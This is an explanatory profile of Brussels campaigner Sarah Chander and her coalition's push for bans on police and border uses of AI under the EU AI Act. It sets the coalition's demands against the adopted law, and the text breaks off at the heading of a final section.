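# Sarah Chander on racism, surveillance and the EU AI Act

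## Who is Sarah Chander, and what was the EU deciding?

Sarah Chander is a Brussels-based campaigner for racial and migrant justice. She led civil society's lobbying on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the EU adopted in 2024. She was then at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of organisations that defend civil liberties in the digital world, and coordinated a coalition of about 150 groups that wanted the law to forbid several uses of AI by police and border authorities. The coalition won only part of what it asked for. Chander now directs the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, which she co-founded. Much of her work concerns "racialised" people, a term campaigners use for people whom a society marks out as members of a race and treats differently.

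### From anti-racism work to AI policy

Chander has a law degree from the University of Warwick and a master's in migration, mobility and development from SOAS in London. She worked on youth employment policy for the UK civil service and was active in movements against immigration detention. She then worked in advocacy at the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), where she covered anti-discrimination law, hate crime and racial profiling. According to EDRi's *Welcoming our new Senior Policy Advisor Sarah Chander!* (2020), she began to study how police and immigration authorities use technology, and how employers use AI in recruitment, while at ENAR.

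EDRi announced Chander's appointment on 11 March 2020. Her brief covered AI, discrimination, online advertising, hate speech, and the links between EDRi's work and other social issues. EDRi's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a network of more than 50 members and affiliates, including the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club and the London-based Privacy International, with a Brussels office of sixteen people. EDRi spends much of its time on encryption, data protection and state surveillance.

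While at EDRi she also co-founded Equinox, with Claire Gilder, who works on gender equality and human rights policy, and Alfiaz Vaiya, who had coordinated an anti-racism group in the European Parliament. The EU had just produced an Action Plan on Anti-Racism, and Equinox's *Community Agreement* (2021) says the group aimed to influence how the Commission carried it out by involving the communities the plan was meant to help. Equinox published its first report in March 2021, just before the first EU Anti-Racism Summit. In the press release, *People of colour-led initiative asks Brussels to 'fundamentally rethink' approach* (2021), Chander said the EU should examine what it had itself done to worsen racial inequality. She held both positions for about three years, so a statement from that period may represent EDRi, Equinox or only her own view.

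She worked at EDRi throughout the negotiation that produced the December 2023 deal on the AI Act, and left in the first months of 2024. EDRi's *#PrivacyCamp24* (2024), a summary of the network's 24 January conference, still lists her as Senior Policy Advisor. By May, biographies such as her profile for CPDP, a data protection conference, listed the job as a former role. In October the AI Now Institute, an American research group, introduced her as director of Equinox, where she coordinates advocacy and work with other movements. Equinox also runs a network on migrant justice and, with a group of researchers and artists, a coalition that studies the computing infrastructure behind public services and the military.

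### Campaigning with other movements

Chander's approach to campaigning starts from the weakness of digital-rights groups. In 2023, when EDRi turned twenty, she said in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi* that these groups faced both governments and large technology companies, and "we cannot contest this alone". She argued that the field had to change so that it could connect with movements for social, racial and economic justice.

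The clearest product of this approach is #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition on surveillance technology in policing and migration control. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, members said that EDRi began to assemble a broad alliance on the AI Act in 2020, before the Commission had published a proposal. Chander recalled that the alliance's members soon saw the need for a separate group on migration. That group drew on research by Petra Molnar, who studies border technology, as it collected cases of harm, drafted joint amendments and lobbied. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, said the meetings were still improvised at the end of 2021. The group became more organised partly because some policymakers, and some people in the digital-rights field, claimed that migration was not a digital-rights issue.

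The coalition took its public name, #ProtectNotSurveil, in February 2023. Access Now's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move* lists four lead organisations: Access Now, EDRi, the Refugee Law Lab and PICUM, a platform that works for undocumented migrants. "People on the move" is the campaigners' term for migrants, asylum seekers and refugees. Other members include Equinox, ENAR, Amnesty International and the civil liberties group Statewatch. Chander now co-leads the coalition.

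Most of these are professional organisations with staff who know how Brussels works, and Chander has acknowledged that this is a limitation. After the Act passed, she said the coalition still had "a long way to go" in making itself useful to grassroots and migrant-led groups, and she named the Greek Forum of Migrants as one it hoped to work with more closely.

At EDRi's January 2024 conference, she asked the digital-rights field for three changes. It should treat climate, migration and racism as digital-rights issues. It should stop shutting out people without technical expertise and stop taking more from other movements than it gives them. And it should give up "reformist" methods in favour of whatever would change the system itself. These are EDRi's paraphrases of her remarks. The last demand is in tension with her own record, since drafting amendments to the AI Act is a reformist method,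 and the European Parliament's final vote on the Act was seven weeks away. In practice she seems to want both reform and systemic change. Her plan for #ProtectNotSurveil after the Act was to keep influencing EU laws while building up the movement outside them.

### Decolonising Digital Rights

Chander's other large project at EDRi applied the criticism to the digital rights field itself. The Digital Freedom Fund (DFF), which supports court cases on digital rights in Europe, started the project under its then director, Nani Jansen Reventlow, and EDRi joined as co-host. Chander ran EDRi's side, and her counterpart at DFF was Laurence Meyer. The two organisations have given both 2019 and 2020 as the start date. Digital Freedom Fund's *Decolonising Digital Rights* reports that the idea came up at several annual strategy meetings before formal consultations opened in 2020, which may explain the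 two dates.

The Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) uses "decolonising" for a process that treats racism, sexism and similar forms of oppression as rooted in a history of colonisation and kept alive by the way institutions work today. On this view, hiring a more diverse staff would not be enough, because the same people would still set the priorities and distribute the money. In DFF and EDRi's *Creating Conditions for a Decolonised Digital Rights Field* (2021), Meyer and Chander gave the example of many communities whose first digital-rights problem is getting a device or the electricity to run it, which is far from the field's usual agenda.

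Thirty people from digital-rights and social justice groups then designed a programme of change, in working groups on subjects such as funding and partnerships. The work went slowly. At a meeting in October 2021, participants complained that the organisers were rushing them into producing documents. In *Decolonising Digital Rights*, Meyer and Chander (2021) conceded that they had risked putting deadlines and visible results for funders ahead of relationships. The final meeting took place in Morocco in December 2022. Participants with European passports travelled easily, while some with African citizenship never got an answer to their visa applications and could not attend.

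The draft programme appeared in April 2023 in *Decolonising the Digital Rights Field in Europe* (Meyer and Chander, 2023). Meyer and Chander wrote it on behalf of the thirty participants, and neither EDRi nor DFF adopted it as a formal position. Its main proposal was an annual summer school at which racial, social and economic justice groups would set the agenda for digital-rights work and publish a manifesto. A "learning and design lab" would bring funders together with the people their decisions affect to redesign the whole grant process, from the application form to the end of the grant. The draft also proposed paid go-betweens, or "movement doulas", to connect community groups with digital-rights organisations, and research into the colonial origins of funders' wealth that would lead to recommendations for reparations.

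The draft listed some first indicators of success, such as shared decision-making, pay for the extra burden on marginalised staff, and collective control over where funding goes. These indicators describe a direction but set no amounts or dates, so an outsider would find it hard to say when the field had met them.

In EDRi and Digital Freedom Fund (DFF)'s *Decolonising Digital Rights* (2023), Meyer and Chander also argued that their own employers should not lead the work for long, and that leadership should pass to organisations with a longer anti-colonial and anti-racist practice. A new body, Weaving Liberation, took over the programme in 2024, though DFF still hosts it. By then the process had produced a plan and an organisation to carry it out, but the attempt to change the field was only beginning.

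### How the AI Act works

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It has two purposes that sometimes conflict. Smuha (2025) writes in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Union wanted a harmonised and competitive single market for AI, and also wanted to show its commitment to protecting its core values from the technology's harmful effects.

The Act does this by sorting uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, often with exceptions. One banned practice is "social scoring", in which an authority rates people on their behaviour and then treats them worse in an unrelated part of life.

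High-risk systems, the tier below the prohibited ones, include software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives a welfare benefit. Companies may sell these systems, and employers and public bodies may use them, if they meet certain duties. For example, the provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data and keep technical records, and a person must be able to oversee the system. All other systems are either lightly regulated, like chatbots, which must make clear that they are machines, or free of new duties, like spam filters. During the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which developers build into other products.

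The Act regulates AI mostly according to its use, and only secondarily according to the technology. Face-matching software that unlocks its owner's phone raises no difficulty under the Act, but police are prohibited, with exceptions, from using similar software to search a crowd for suspects as people walk by. Campaigners and governments fought so hard over the lists of "high-risk" and "prohibited" practices because moving a practice from the first list to the second affects whether an authority may use a system at all, rather than just how it may use it.

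### How the law came about

Three institutions make an EU law of this kind. The European Commission, the Union's executive, writes the proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, each agree on their own amendments. Negotiators from all three then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council vote on it. Campaigners do not take part in these meetings and can only try to persuade the people who do, which for Chander's coalition mainly meant members of the Parliament.

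Ide-Kostic (2024) recounts in *Developing the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days as Commission president. A policy paper came first, in February 2020, three weeks before EDRi announced Chander's appointment. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022, the Parliament voted on its position in June 2023, and the trilogues began that same month.

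The negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023. It nearly collapsed over general-purpose models rather than policing. France and Germany feared that strict rules on these models would hold back European companies, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Act on track to be formally adopted* (2024). Belgium, which was chairing the Council, offered the text on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and the member states' representatives endorsed it unanimously on 2 February 2024. The Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Other duties were to follow in stages, but another EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them in 2026.

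### The technologies in dispute

Chander's coalition and its allies concentrated on a handful of uses by police and migration authorities:

- Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, as when a program tells a patrol which streets to drive tonight or gives a teenager a score for the likelihood of offending.
- Remote biometric identification recognises people at a distance from their face or body: a station camera compares each commuter with a watchlist on the spot ("real-time"), or police run the recording through the software the next day ("post").
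- Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups by their physical features, like a shop camera that guesses each customer's age, sex or ethnicity.
- Emotion recognition claims to read feelings or intentions from a face, a voice or a body, and its best-known form at borders is a "lie detector" that watches a traveller answer questions on a webcam.
- Automated risk assessment in migration rates a person as a possible threat or rule-breaker before an official has met them, for example when a tourist fills in an online travel form and a computer checks the answers against risk profiles.
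- Migration forecasting predicts where and when people will try to cross a border, much as a traffic service predicts holiday queues, and a border force can use it to decide where to send its boats.
- Mobile fingerprint identification lets an officer stop someone in the street, scan a finger and find out within moments whether a database holds a match.

Several of these tools depend on large EU databases. Eurodac stores the fingerprints of asylum seekers, and the Schengen Information System holds alerts on wanted or missing people and on foreigners whom a state has refused entry. ETIAS, a travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa, combines data from several such systems, according to the Mixed Migration Centre, a research group. The databases are also growing. Chloé Berthélémy of EDRi said in the coalition's interview that, under a recent reform, Eurodac will collect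 fingerprints from children as young as six and use facial recognition to detect people without legal status.

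## Why did she want bans rather than safeguards?

Chander wanted bans because she thought some uses of AI would discriminate however carefully a company built the system. She said this most directly in 2021, when the journalist Angela Chen asked her in *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center* whether she wanted better safeguards or a ban. Chander told her that predictive policing operates amid so much racial and class inequality that "there is no way you can make a technical tweak" to stop it producing discriminatory results.

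### The argument in her own texts

Her reasoning starts with police databases, which hold the people whom officers stopped, suspected or arrested, so a community that the police watched closely in the past has more entries. Software that learns from those entries will rate the same community as riskier. In *Technology has codified structural racism*, Chander (2020) argued that predictive policing then sends officers back to those areas and people, and each extra encounter carries some risk of violence. Deleting race from the data does not solve the problem, because other details can stand in for it. EDRi's *Structural Racism, Digital Rights and Technology* (2020), a briefing for the Commission, gives the example of postcodes in segregated neighbourhoods.

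She also thought that software makes discrimination harder to fight. In *Data racism*, an article from her last months at ENAR, she used the title phrase for systems that target migrants and people of colour or affect them disproportionately. She wrote that authorities had long profiled people by race, but that the new systems made this appear neutral. A year later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Chander (2021) added that data-driven systems mostly make discrimination harder to identify and contest. People whom a computer has rated as a risk may not know about the rating, let alone which facts produced it.

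The last part of Chander's argument concerns state power. In *Unchecked AI will lead us to a police state*, an October 2023 opinion piece for the news site Context, she wrote that AI gives the police more tools and more legal powers with less accountability. If so, making the technology more accurate would not solve the problem. Better engineering could answer her 2021 complaint that facial recognition misidentifies people of colour, but a camera network that never confused two faces would make it even easier to follow people through a city.

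She also doubted safeguards for practical reasons. In *EU's new artificial intelligence law risks enabling Orwellian surveillance states*, a Euronews article published the day after the Commission's proposal in April 2021, she pointed out that the duties for high-risk systems fell mainly on developers, who would usually check their own compliance. The police forces and migration offices that used the systems had far fewer duties. She feared that the law would give these authorities a "green light", because a system that had passed its checks would look legitimate. She told Chen that she had wanted rules on what people can do after a system has wrongly profiled them.

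### A worked illustration

The numbers here are invented, and Chander did not use them. Two districts, Northside and Southside, have equal populations and 1,000 offences a year each. The city has ten patrols and, out of habit, sends six to Northside and four to Southside. Each patrol records 50 offences a year, and nobody else reports any. After a year the database holds 300 offences for Northside and 200 for Southside, although both have the same amount of crime.

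The next step depends on how the software assigns patrols. The table shows patrols in Northside and Southside under different assumptions, with recorded offences in brackets.

| Assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow each district's share of recorded crime | 6 / 4 (300 / 200) | 6 / 4 (300 / 200) | 6 / 4 (300 / 200) |
| One patrol a year moves to the district with more recorded crime | 6 / 4 (300 / 200) | 7 / 3 (350 / 150) | 8 / 2 (400 / 100) |
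| Patrols follow the share of recorded crime, but residents also report 200 offences in each district | 6 / 4 (500 / 400) | 5.6 / 4.4 (478 / 422) | 5.3 / 4.7 (465 / 435) |

If patrols follow the records, the old imbalance persists, and the city now has a statistic that seems to justify it. If the software concentrates patrols on the worst district, the imbalance grows. By the third year the police record 40% of Northside's offences and 10% of Southside's, so an offender in Northside is four times as likely to end up in the database. But the gap slowly closes when residents report many crimes themselves.

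The loop is therefore strongest for offences that the police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglary, which victims tend to report. The illustration also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevented crime, Northside's figures would fall as more officers arrived. And if Northside really had more crime, some of the extra patrols would be justified.

An analyst could also correct for this fairly easily by dividing the recorded offences by the number of patrols, which gives 50 per patrol in both districts, and sending five patrols to each. Chander's claim that no technical change can help is too strong for a case this simple. But the correction works only if the police know where their officers spent their time, and if officers treat the same behaviour alike in both places. If they arrest teenagers in Northside for something that earns a warning in Southside,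 the records themselves are biased, and adjusting for the number of patrols will not remove that bias.

### Bias as a technical fault

Many policymakers in Brussels saw bias as a flaw in the data or the model that developers should remove. EDRi commissioned two researchers at Delft University of Technology to examine this idea. *Beyond Debiasing* (Balayn and Gürses, 2021) found that EU policy documents overstated what the available debiasing techniques could do, and that relying on these techniques would let technology companies decide what counts as discrimination. In her foreword, Chander accepted that some harm comes from faulty datasets, but argued that most of it comes from using a system in a society that already discriminates.

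The two views lead to different remedies. Suppose a fraud-detection system wrongly flags Roma families more often than others. A developer might collect more data about Roma families so that the model judges them more accurately. Chander would ask whether the authority should be scoring families at all, and she could add that the developer's remedy puts a heavily watched group under more observation. Balayn and Gürses likewise warned policymakers against increasing the surveillance of minorities to remove bias.

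They also drew on the mathematical result that a model cannot satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once. In an example with two groups of 100 people, again using invented numbers, police later re-arrest 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second. A risk score catches half of the future re-arrests in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group are re-arrested. By those two measures it treats the groups equally. Yet it wrongly flags 20 of the 60 people in the first group who are not re-arrested (33%), compared with 10 of the 80 in the second (12.5%). Unless the score predicts perfectly, someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

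This undermines any promise of an "unbiased" system, but it is a weaker argument for a ban than it may seem, because the same arithmetic applies to a police officer who sorts people by instinct. Balayn and Gürses themselves recommended independent audits as well as ways to ban harmful services.

### What happened in the Netherlands

Chander took most of her European examples from the Netherlands. In a July 2023 Euronews article, she described how the Dutch government used AI to predict fraud among parents who claimed childcare benefits. The government wrongly investigated parents, and families lost money they depended on. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration, partly because its risk scoring had used applicants' nationality. The Berkman Klein Center's *Automated racism* (2021) excerpts an article in which Nani Jansen Reventlow of the Digital Freedom Fund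 called the affair institutional racism.

The scandal is strong evidence that risk scoring can seriously harm the people Chander is concerned about. It is weaker evidence that safeguards cannot work, because a properly enforced rule against using nationality would have removed one of the worst features. A later Dutch case fits her argument better. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), a system for detecting abuse of student grants was more likely to select students from racialised groups and students in vocational education for investigation.

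Her main policing example was Amsterdam. In 2011 the city created the Top600, a list of people who had committed robberies, burglaries and other serious offences, and gave them both close policing and social support. A few years later it added the Top400, for people aged 12 to 23 who officials thought might go on to commit similar offences. The Public Interest Litigation Project (PILP), a Dutch legal group, obtained more than 4,000 pages of official documents. PILP's *A top-down crime prevention strategy in Amsterdam* (2022) reports that a young person could qualify for the Top400 after an arrest on suspicion of a serious crime if at least three of seven further criteria applied. These included having changed primary school three times and having been involved in a domestic violence incident, even as a victim or witness.

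For two years the city also used ProKid+, a police algorithm that estimates who will offend. In 2016 the city used it to put 125 minors on the list, some of whom had no serious criminal record. Officials advised staff not to tell parents the tool's name or the predicted likelihood of an offence. This directly supports Chander's claim about opacity, because parents cannot challenge a prediction that officials hide from them.

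PILP also found signs of a feedback loop. A young person stayed on the list for at least two years, and the city decided whether to extend that period based on police records of their behaviour. Case managers reported that officers constantly asked one boy for his identity papers. More police attention could produce more records, which could keep him on the list, though PILP presents this as a risk and did not measure it. A young man on the Top600 gave a similar account to Taipei Times (2021). The police listed him at 14, after two arrests for street robbery, and he said officers then raided his home whenever a crime happened nearby.

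The evidence on race is thinner than Chander suggested. She wrote in 2023 that an investigation had found Moroccan and Surinamese suspects over-represented in the Top600, which she described as a system for identifying "potential" violent criminals. PILP describes it as a list of known offenders. The city's documents did note that young Moroccan and Surinamese suspects were over-represented, but this could reflect biased policing, differences in offending, or both. PILP found no data on ethnicity for the Top400 and relied on a map showing that the young people were concentrated in poorer and migrant neighbourhoods.

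Later evidence casts doubt on whether the approach worked. NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025) reports that a government research centre found no reduction in reoffending, and that a comparable group outside the programme reoffended slightly less. The researchers thought the severe problems of people on the list might explain the result, and noted that the city had not run the programme as planned. The city decided to rename the programme, check more often whether people still belonged on the list, and stop targeting younger brothers and sisters because of the stigma.

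A legal challenge to the Top400 ended less clearly. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, had prepared to sue the city. Its *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026) recounts that officials agreed to stop covert observation by street coaches and to limit what they told schools. The mayor then refused a settlement, insisting that the city had done nothing unlawful. By then the policy changes and the city's only temporary use of the algorithm had weakened the case, and the campaigners dropped it. The young people the algorithm selected received no compensation.

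The best practical argument for a ban is probably that a legal challenge may come only after the harm. Yet older law has sometimes been enough without an AI Act, as in two cases Chander cited. A Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a welfare fraud detection system that the government used mainly in low-income areas, breached human rights. The UK Home Office dropped an algorithm for sorting visa applications in 2020 after campaigners took the department to court.

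### Skin colour and immigration status

In April 2023, as the Parliament was settling its position, Chander and Alyna Smith, then deputy director of PICUM, applied the argument to migration. In *As AI Act vote nears*, they argued that lawmakers were ready to ban some policing tools while leaving migrants with little protection. They described how police in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden could take fingerprints in the street to check someone's immigration status. Officers cannot see whether someone has a residence permit, so they use skin colour as a proxy. They then stop citizens of colour along with migrants, and a quicker scanner lets them make more stops.

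A Greek programme would go further by giving police smart devices that scan faces to find undocumented people. Chander and Smith cited a challenge by local human rights groups, not a finding by a court or regulator, so the case illustrates the danger but doesn't show how often it occurs. The racial profiling would begin before the scan, when the officer chooses whom to stop, so even a perfectly accurate device could not correct it.

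Their other examples concern people who have not yet arrived. The EU planned to use algorithms to assess the risk posed by visitors, even though, they argued, visa decisions already reflect a colonial history. In 2025, Statewatch reported that eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's migration and policing databases, was building tools to profile and assess travellers. Chander and Smith also worried about forecasts of migration routes. Aid agencies can use these forecasts to prepare shelter, but border forces can use them to push people back before they can ask for asylum.

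They then accused the EU of suspending its own standards at the border. In their view, the plan to expand Eurodac contradicted the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They said this double standard should be called racism.

A year earlier, in *Ending Fortress Europe*, Hashmi and Chander (2022) had argued that nationality often works as a proxy for race. This partly answers the objection that states are allowed to treat citizens and foreigners differently, and that a double standard based on citizenship is not necessarily racist. Hashmi and Chander criticised a proposal to apply a special border procedure to asylum seekers from countries whose applicants succeed less than 20% of the time, because it would cast doubt on a person's claim before anyone had heard it. They also compared the welcome for Ukrainians in 2022 with the treatment of people fleeing other wars, and cited reports that Black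 and brown people escaping Ukraine faced profiling and detention.

The comparison shows that governments can choose a more generous policy, but it does not isolate race as the cause, since Ukraine is also a neighbour and many of those who faced worse treatment held other nationalities. The 20% rule can also be applied without AI. Chander's objection to border technology is partly an objection to the migration policy it serves, and evidence about algorithms alone will not persuade someone who supports that policy.

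### The case for keeping the tools

Governments gave serious reasons for wanting these tools. When a child disappears or an armed suspect is on the run, the first hours matter, and software can compare a photograph with thousands of faces in a station far faster than officers can. Most people who walk past the camera will never be stopped, and a law can require police to get a judge's approval and delete every face that does not match. Supporters can reasonably ask why the police should have to search by eye.

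Big public events add to the pressure. France brought in AI video surveillance for the 2024 Paris Olympics. Popular Science's *Swimming, soccer, and surveillance* quotes then interior minister Gérald Darmanin as insisting that the software would recognise "situations" rather than individuals. Scientific American acknowledged a legitimate need for security surveillance, pointing to the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, but said the measures should be proportionate to the risk.

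In her July 2023 article, Chander answered the argument about missing children by asking whether more surveillance means more safety, and who is safer when the state can watch everyone. These are fair questions, but they do not address a tightly limited search for one child. She was more specific about the exceptions for terrorism and serious crime when she spoke to Chen. She said that counter-terrorism policies in Europe already lead to excessive profiling of Muslims, and that the proposed list of serious crimes ran from murder to "swindling". An exception that wide could make facial recognition routine.

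Another objection is that the alternative to an algorithm is usually a person, who may be more biased. An auditor can rerun software's decisions with one detail changed and then correct the software, but nobody can rerun an officer's decisions. Amsterdam made a similar case for using an algorithm to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government systems, the city said that staff were making these choices themselves and that it wanted to test whether software would lead to fewer investigations of innocent applicants. It dropped the tool after a pilot. Still, only a comparison like this can show whether a particular system is fairer than the staff it assists, and Chander's articles on the Act do not attempt one. Her point about false neutrality is relevant, though, because people may question a computer's judgement less than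 an officer's.

Even a favourable comparison would not settle the whole disagreement. An extra patrol may burden a teenager whom officers keep stopping but reassure a shopkeeper who has been robbed twice. Chander gives most weight to the teenager, and in the Context article she asked who protects people from the police. Data can show how often officers stop each group and whether crime falls, but people who accept the same data can still disagree about how many unjustified stops are acceptable to prevent one robbery.

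Others who share many of her concerns have trusted strict conditions more than she does. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the Dutch data protection authority warned that algorithms could again destroy people's lives, but also thought they could help government work more smoothly. Amnesty called for strict regulation of risk profiling in response to the student-grant case.

Chander wanted bans on only some uses of AI. She told Chen that she had not researched every high-risk use in detail and that safeguards might be enough for some, as long as someone other than the developer did the checking. Hashmi and Chander wanted the AI Act to ensure that surveillance and risk assessment of migrants were "prohibited or restricted with safeguards". Chander and Smith blamed handheld scanners for racial profiling but asked only that the law classify them as high-risk.

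## What did her coalition ask for, and what did the law give?

The AI Act partly bans most of the policing tools that Chander's coalition wanted to outlaw, but leaves the main migration tools legal. It also requires rights impact assessments and a public register, as the coalition asked, but keeps much of what police and migration authorities do out of public view.

### Three joint texts

The coalition published its first full list of demands on 30 November 2021, seven months after the Commission's proposal. The number of signatory organisations differs slightly by source: 114 in the text of Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), 115 in Pingen's *Civil Society Organisations Call for Prioritisation of Fundamental Rights in AIA* (2022), and 120 in EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021).

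The signatories set out nine goals. They wanted to ban emotion recognition, predictive policing and all remote biometric identification in public, whether live or from recordings. They also wanted to ban profiling of migrants where it restricted the right to seek asylum or made procedures unfair. They wanted anyone using a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the use publicly. They also asked for a quick way to add new practices to the banned list. They warned that the Commission expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 full-time staff to supervise the law.

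The open letter of December 2022 dealt only with migration. Amnesty International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* lists 161 organisations and 29 individuals as signatories. The letter's demands were tougher than those of 2021, when the coalition had asked only for migration forecasts to count as high-risk. The signatories now wanted to ban forecasts that authorities use to stop people from moving, all automated risk profiling of migrants, and facial recognition at borders and around detention centres. They wanted border drones, thermal cameras and mobile fingerprint scanners to count as high-risk.

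The third text, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, came out in July 2023, just after the trilogues began. Chander publicised it in Euronews and said it had 150 signatories. Much of it responded to the Council, which wanted to exempt national security and had added exceptions for police and migration control. The signatories also said a ban on predictive policing should cover forecasts about places as well as people, and they opposed letting companies decide whether their own systems were high-risk.

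EDRi helped to draft all three texts, and Equinox signed those of 2021 and 2023. Each text lists its drafters by organisation, so it is impossible to tell which passages Chander wrote. Her role as an organiser is clearer. In April 2024 coalition members published a joint assessment of the law, Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), and thanked her for leading their core group for three years.

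### The demands and the final law

The Parliament's text came much closer to the coalition's position than the final law did. On 14 June 2023 the Parliament voted to ban all live facial recognition in public spaces and most retrospective use. The centre-right European People's Party had tried to overturn this part of the text. In *European Parliament on AI Act* (Social Europe, 2023), Chander and her EDRi colleague Ella Jakubowska called the result "in many ways a win for fundamental rights", but criticised the Parliament for refusing to ban discriminatory profiling of migrants or the use of AI to help push people back illegally at borders.

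The table compares the coalition's demands with the Parliament's position and the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law | Main exception or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban live facial recognition in public, by anyone | Ban | Article 5(1)(h) bans police use | Searches for victims and missing people, serious threats, suspects in listed crimes |
| Ban retrospective facial recognition in public | Ban on most uses | Article 26(10) makes police get authorisation | First identification of a suspect |
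| Ban predictive policing of people, groups and places | Ban on predictive policing | Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality | Forecasts about places; support for a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Ban emotion recognition | Ban in education, work, policing and at borders | Article 5(1)(f) bans it in education and at work | Medical and safety uses; police and border use stays legal |
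| Ban biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, and all of it in public spaces | Ban for sensitive traits | Article 5(1)(g) bans inferring race, beliefs, sexual orientation and a few other traits | Some law enforcement uses; age and sex are not on the list |
| Ban risk profiling of migrants | No ban | Annex III makes it high-risk | Older EU databases have until the end of 2030 |
| Ban forecasts used to stop migration | No ban | No ban | Forecasts are not on the high-risk list either |
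| Require all users of high-risk AI to publish a rights impact assessment | Backed impact assessments | Article 27 requires assessments | No duty to consult affected people; police and migration summaries stay secret |
| Register all high-risk uses publicly | Backed transparency duties | Article 49 covers developers and public authorities | Private users need not register; police and migration entries are not public |
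| Give people and organisations rights to complain and get redress | Backed complaints and explanations, but not complaints by public-interest groups | Articles 85 and 86 | The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems |

### How far the bans reach

The exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition have strict conditions. Under Article 5, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, police may use the technology only in a country that has passed a law allowing it. They must assess the effect on rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. They may search only for a specific person, and a match alone cannot justify a decision that harms someone. If the target is a suspect, the offence must be listed in an annex to the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least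 four years. "Swindling", which Chander had complained about in 2021, is no longer on the list.

The rules for recordings are much looser. If a demonstrator broke a shop window, police could not use live facial recognition to find the culprit, because ordinary criminal damage is not a listed offence. But they could run footage of the crime through facial recognition the next day. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 26.10*, police normally need authorisation no later than 48 hours after such a search, but not when they are first identifying a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. Other laws, including data protection law, still apply. Amnesty International and its partners argued that the Act's safeguard was weaker than existing data protection law and that police could easily get around it.

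The predictive policing ban also depends on its wording. It applies to predictions about "a natural person", so software that tells a patrol which streets to drive falls outside it. For software that scores individuals, the important word is "solely". A city that scored teenagers only on their personality and home circumstances would probably break the law. If staff also considered evidence of a particular crime, the city could argue that the software only supported their judgement. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers schemes like Amsterdam's Top400, which used both kinds of information.

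Campaigners sometimes made the law sound weaker than it is. The joint assessment describes the ban on biometric categorisation as applying at work and in education, but Article 5 sets no such limit. A shop, for example, may not use cameras to infer each customer's race. *A dangerous precedent*, published by the migration coalition #ProtectNotSurveil on the day of the Parliament's final vote, claims that the bans do not extend to migration. That is true of the ban on emotion recognition, so border guards may still use AI "lie detectors" under the rules for high-risk systems. But migration authorities have no general exemption from the bans on inferring race from biometric data and on building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet.

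The coalition also complained that the high-risk list left out fingerprint scanners and other biometric identification systems. Yet one of the four migration uses listed in Annex III is AI that identifies people, except to verify travel documents. A scanner that uses AI to check someone's immigration status may therefore be high-risk, as Chander and Smith had asked.

On redress, the joint assessment says public-interest organisations cannot complain to supervisors, but Article 85 allows complaints from any "natural or legal person", which includes organisations. Campaigners had a stronger case when they questioned whether supervisors could act on complaints and whether people would get explanations they could understand.

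### The exceptions for the state

The Act does not apply to AI that a government or company develops or uses solely for national security. Governments can defend this exemption legally because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Amnesty International and its partners replied that EU case law requires a justification in each case. They feared that a government could introduce mass biometric surveillance simply by invoking national security.

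The word "solely" should prevent the most obvious abuse, since the Act should apply to cameras that a police force uses to look for both spies and burglars. But someone has to check what the cameras are used for, and the coalition saw no clear national procedure for this.

Secret registration is closer to the centre of Chander's critique. Police and migration authorities record their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that supervisors can read but the public cannot, including journalists, lawyers and the people affected. The entries also leave out some information, such as the data used for training. There are good reasons to keep some operational details secret, since a smuggler who knew what triggered an alert could avoid it, but it is harder to see why the public should not know that an authority uses a system. The Act's secrecy could put people elsewhere in the same position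 as the Amsterdam parents whose children the police algorithm had scored.

The EU's migration databases got extra time to comply. Springlex's *Article 111* (2024) sets a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI in large EU databases, if it was in use before 2 August 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex X* lists these databases, including the Schengen Information System. The coalition considered this long enough for surveillance to become normal. But the Commission's original proposal would have exempted many of these systems, so the deadline is also a partial success. The delay does not apply to prohibited practices, which are already illegal in these databases.

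EU agencies are developing more tools. Statewatch's *Cop out* reports that the EU Asylum Agency is working on software to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from the way they speak. A wrong result could undermine a genuine claim, and the applicant could contest that result only if they knew about the software.

### Was it a failure?

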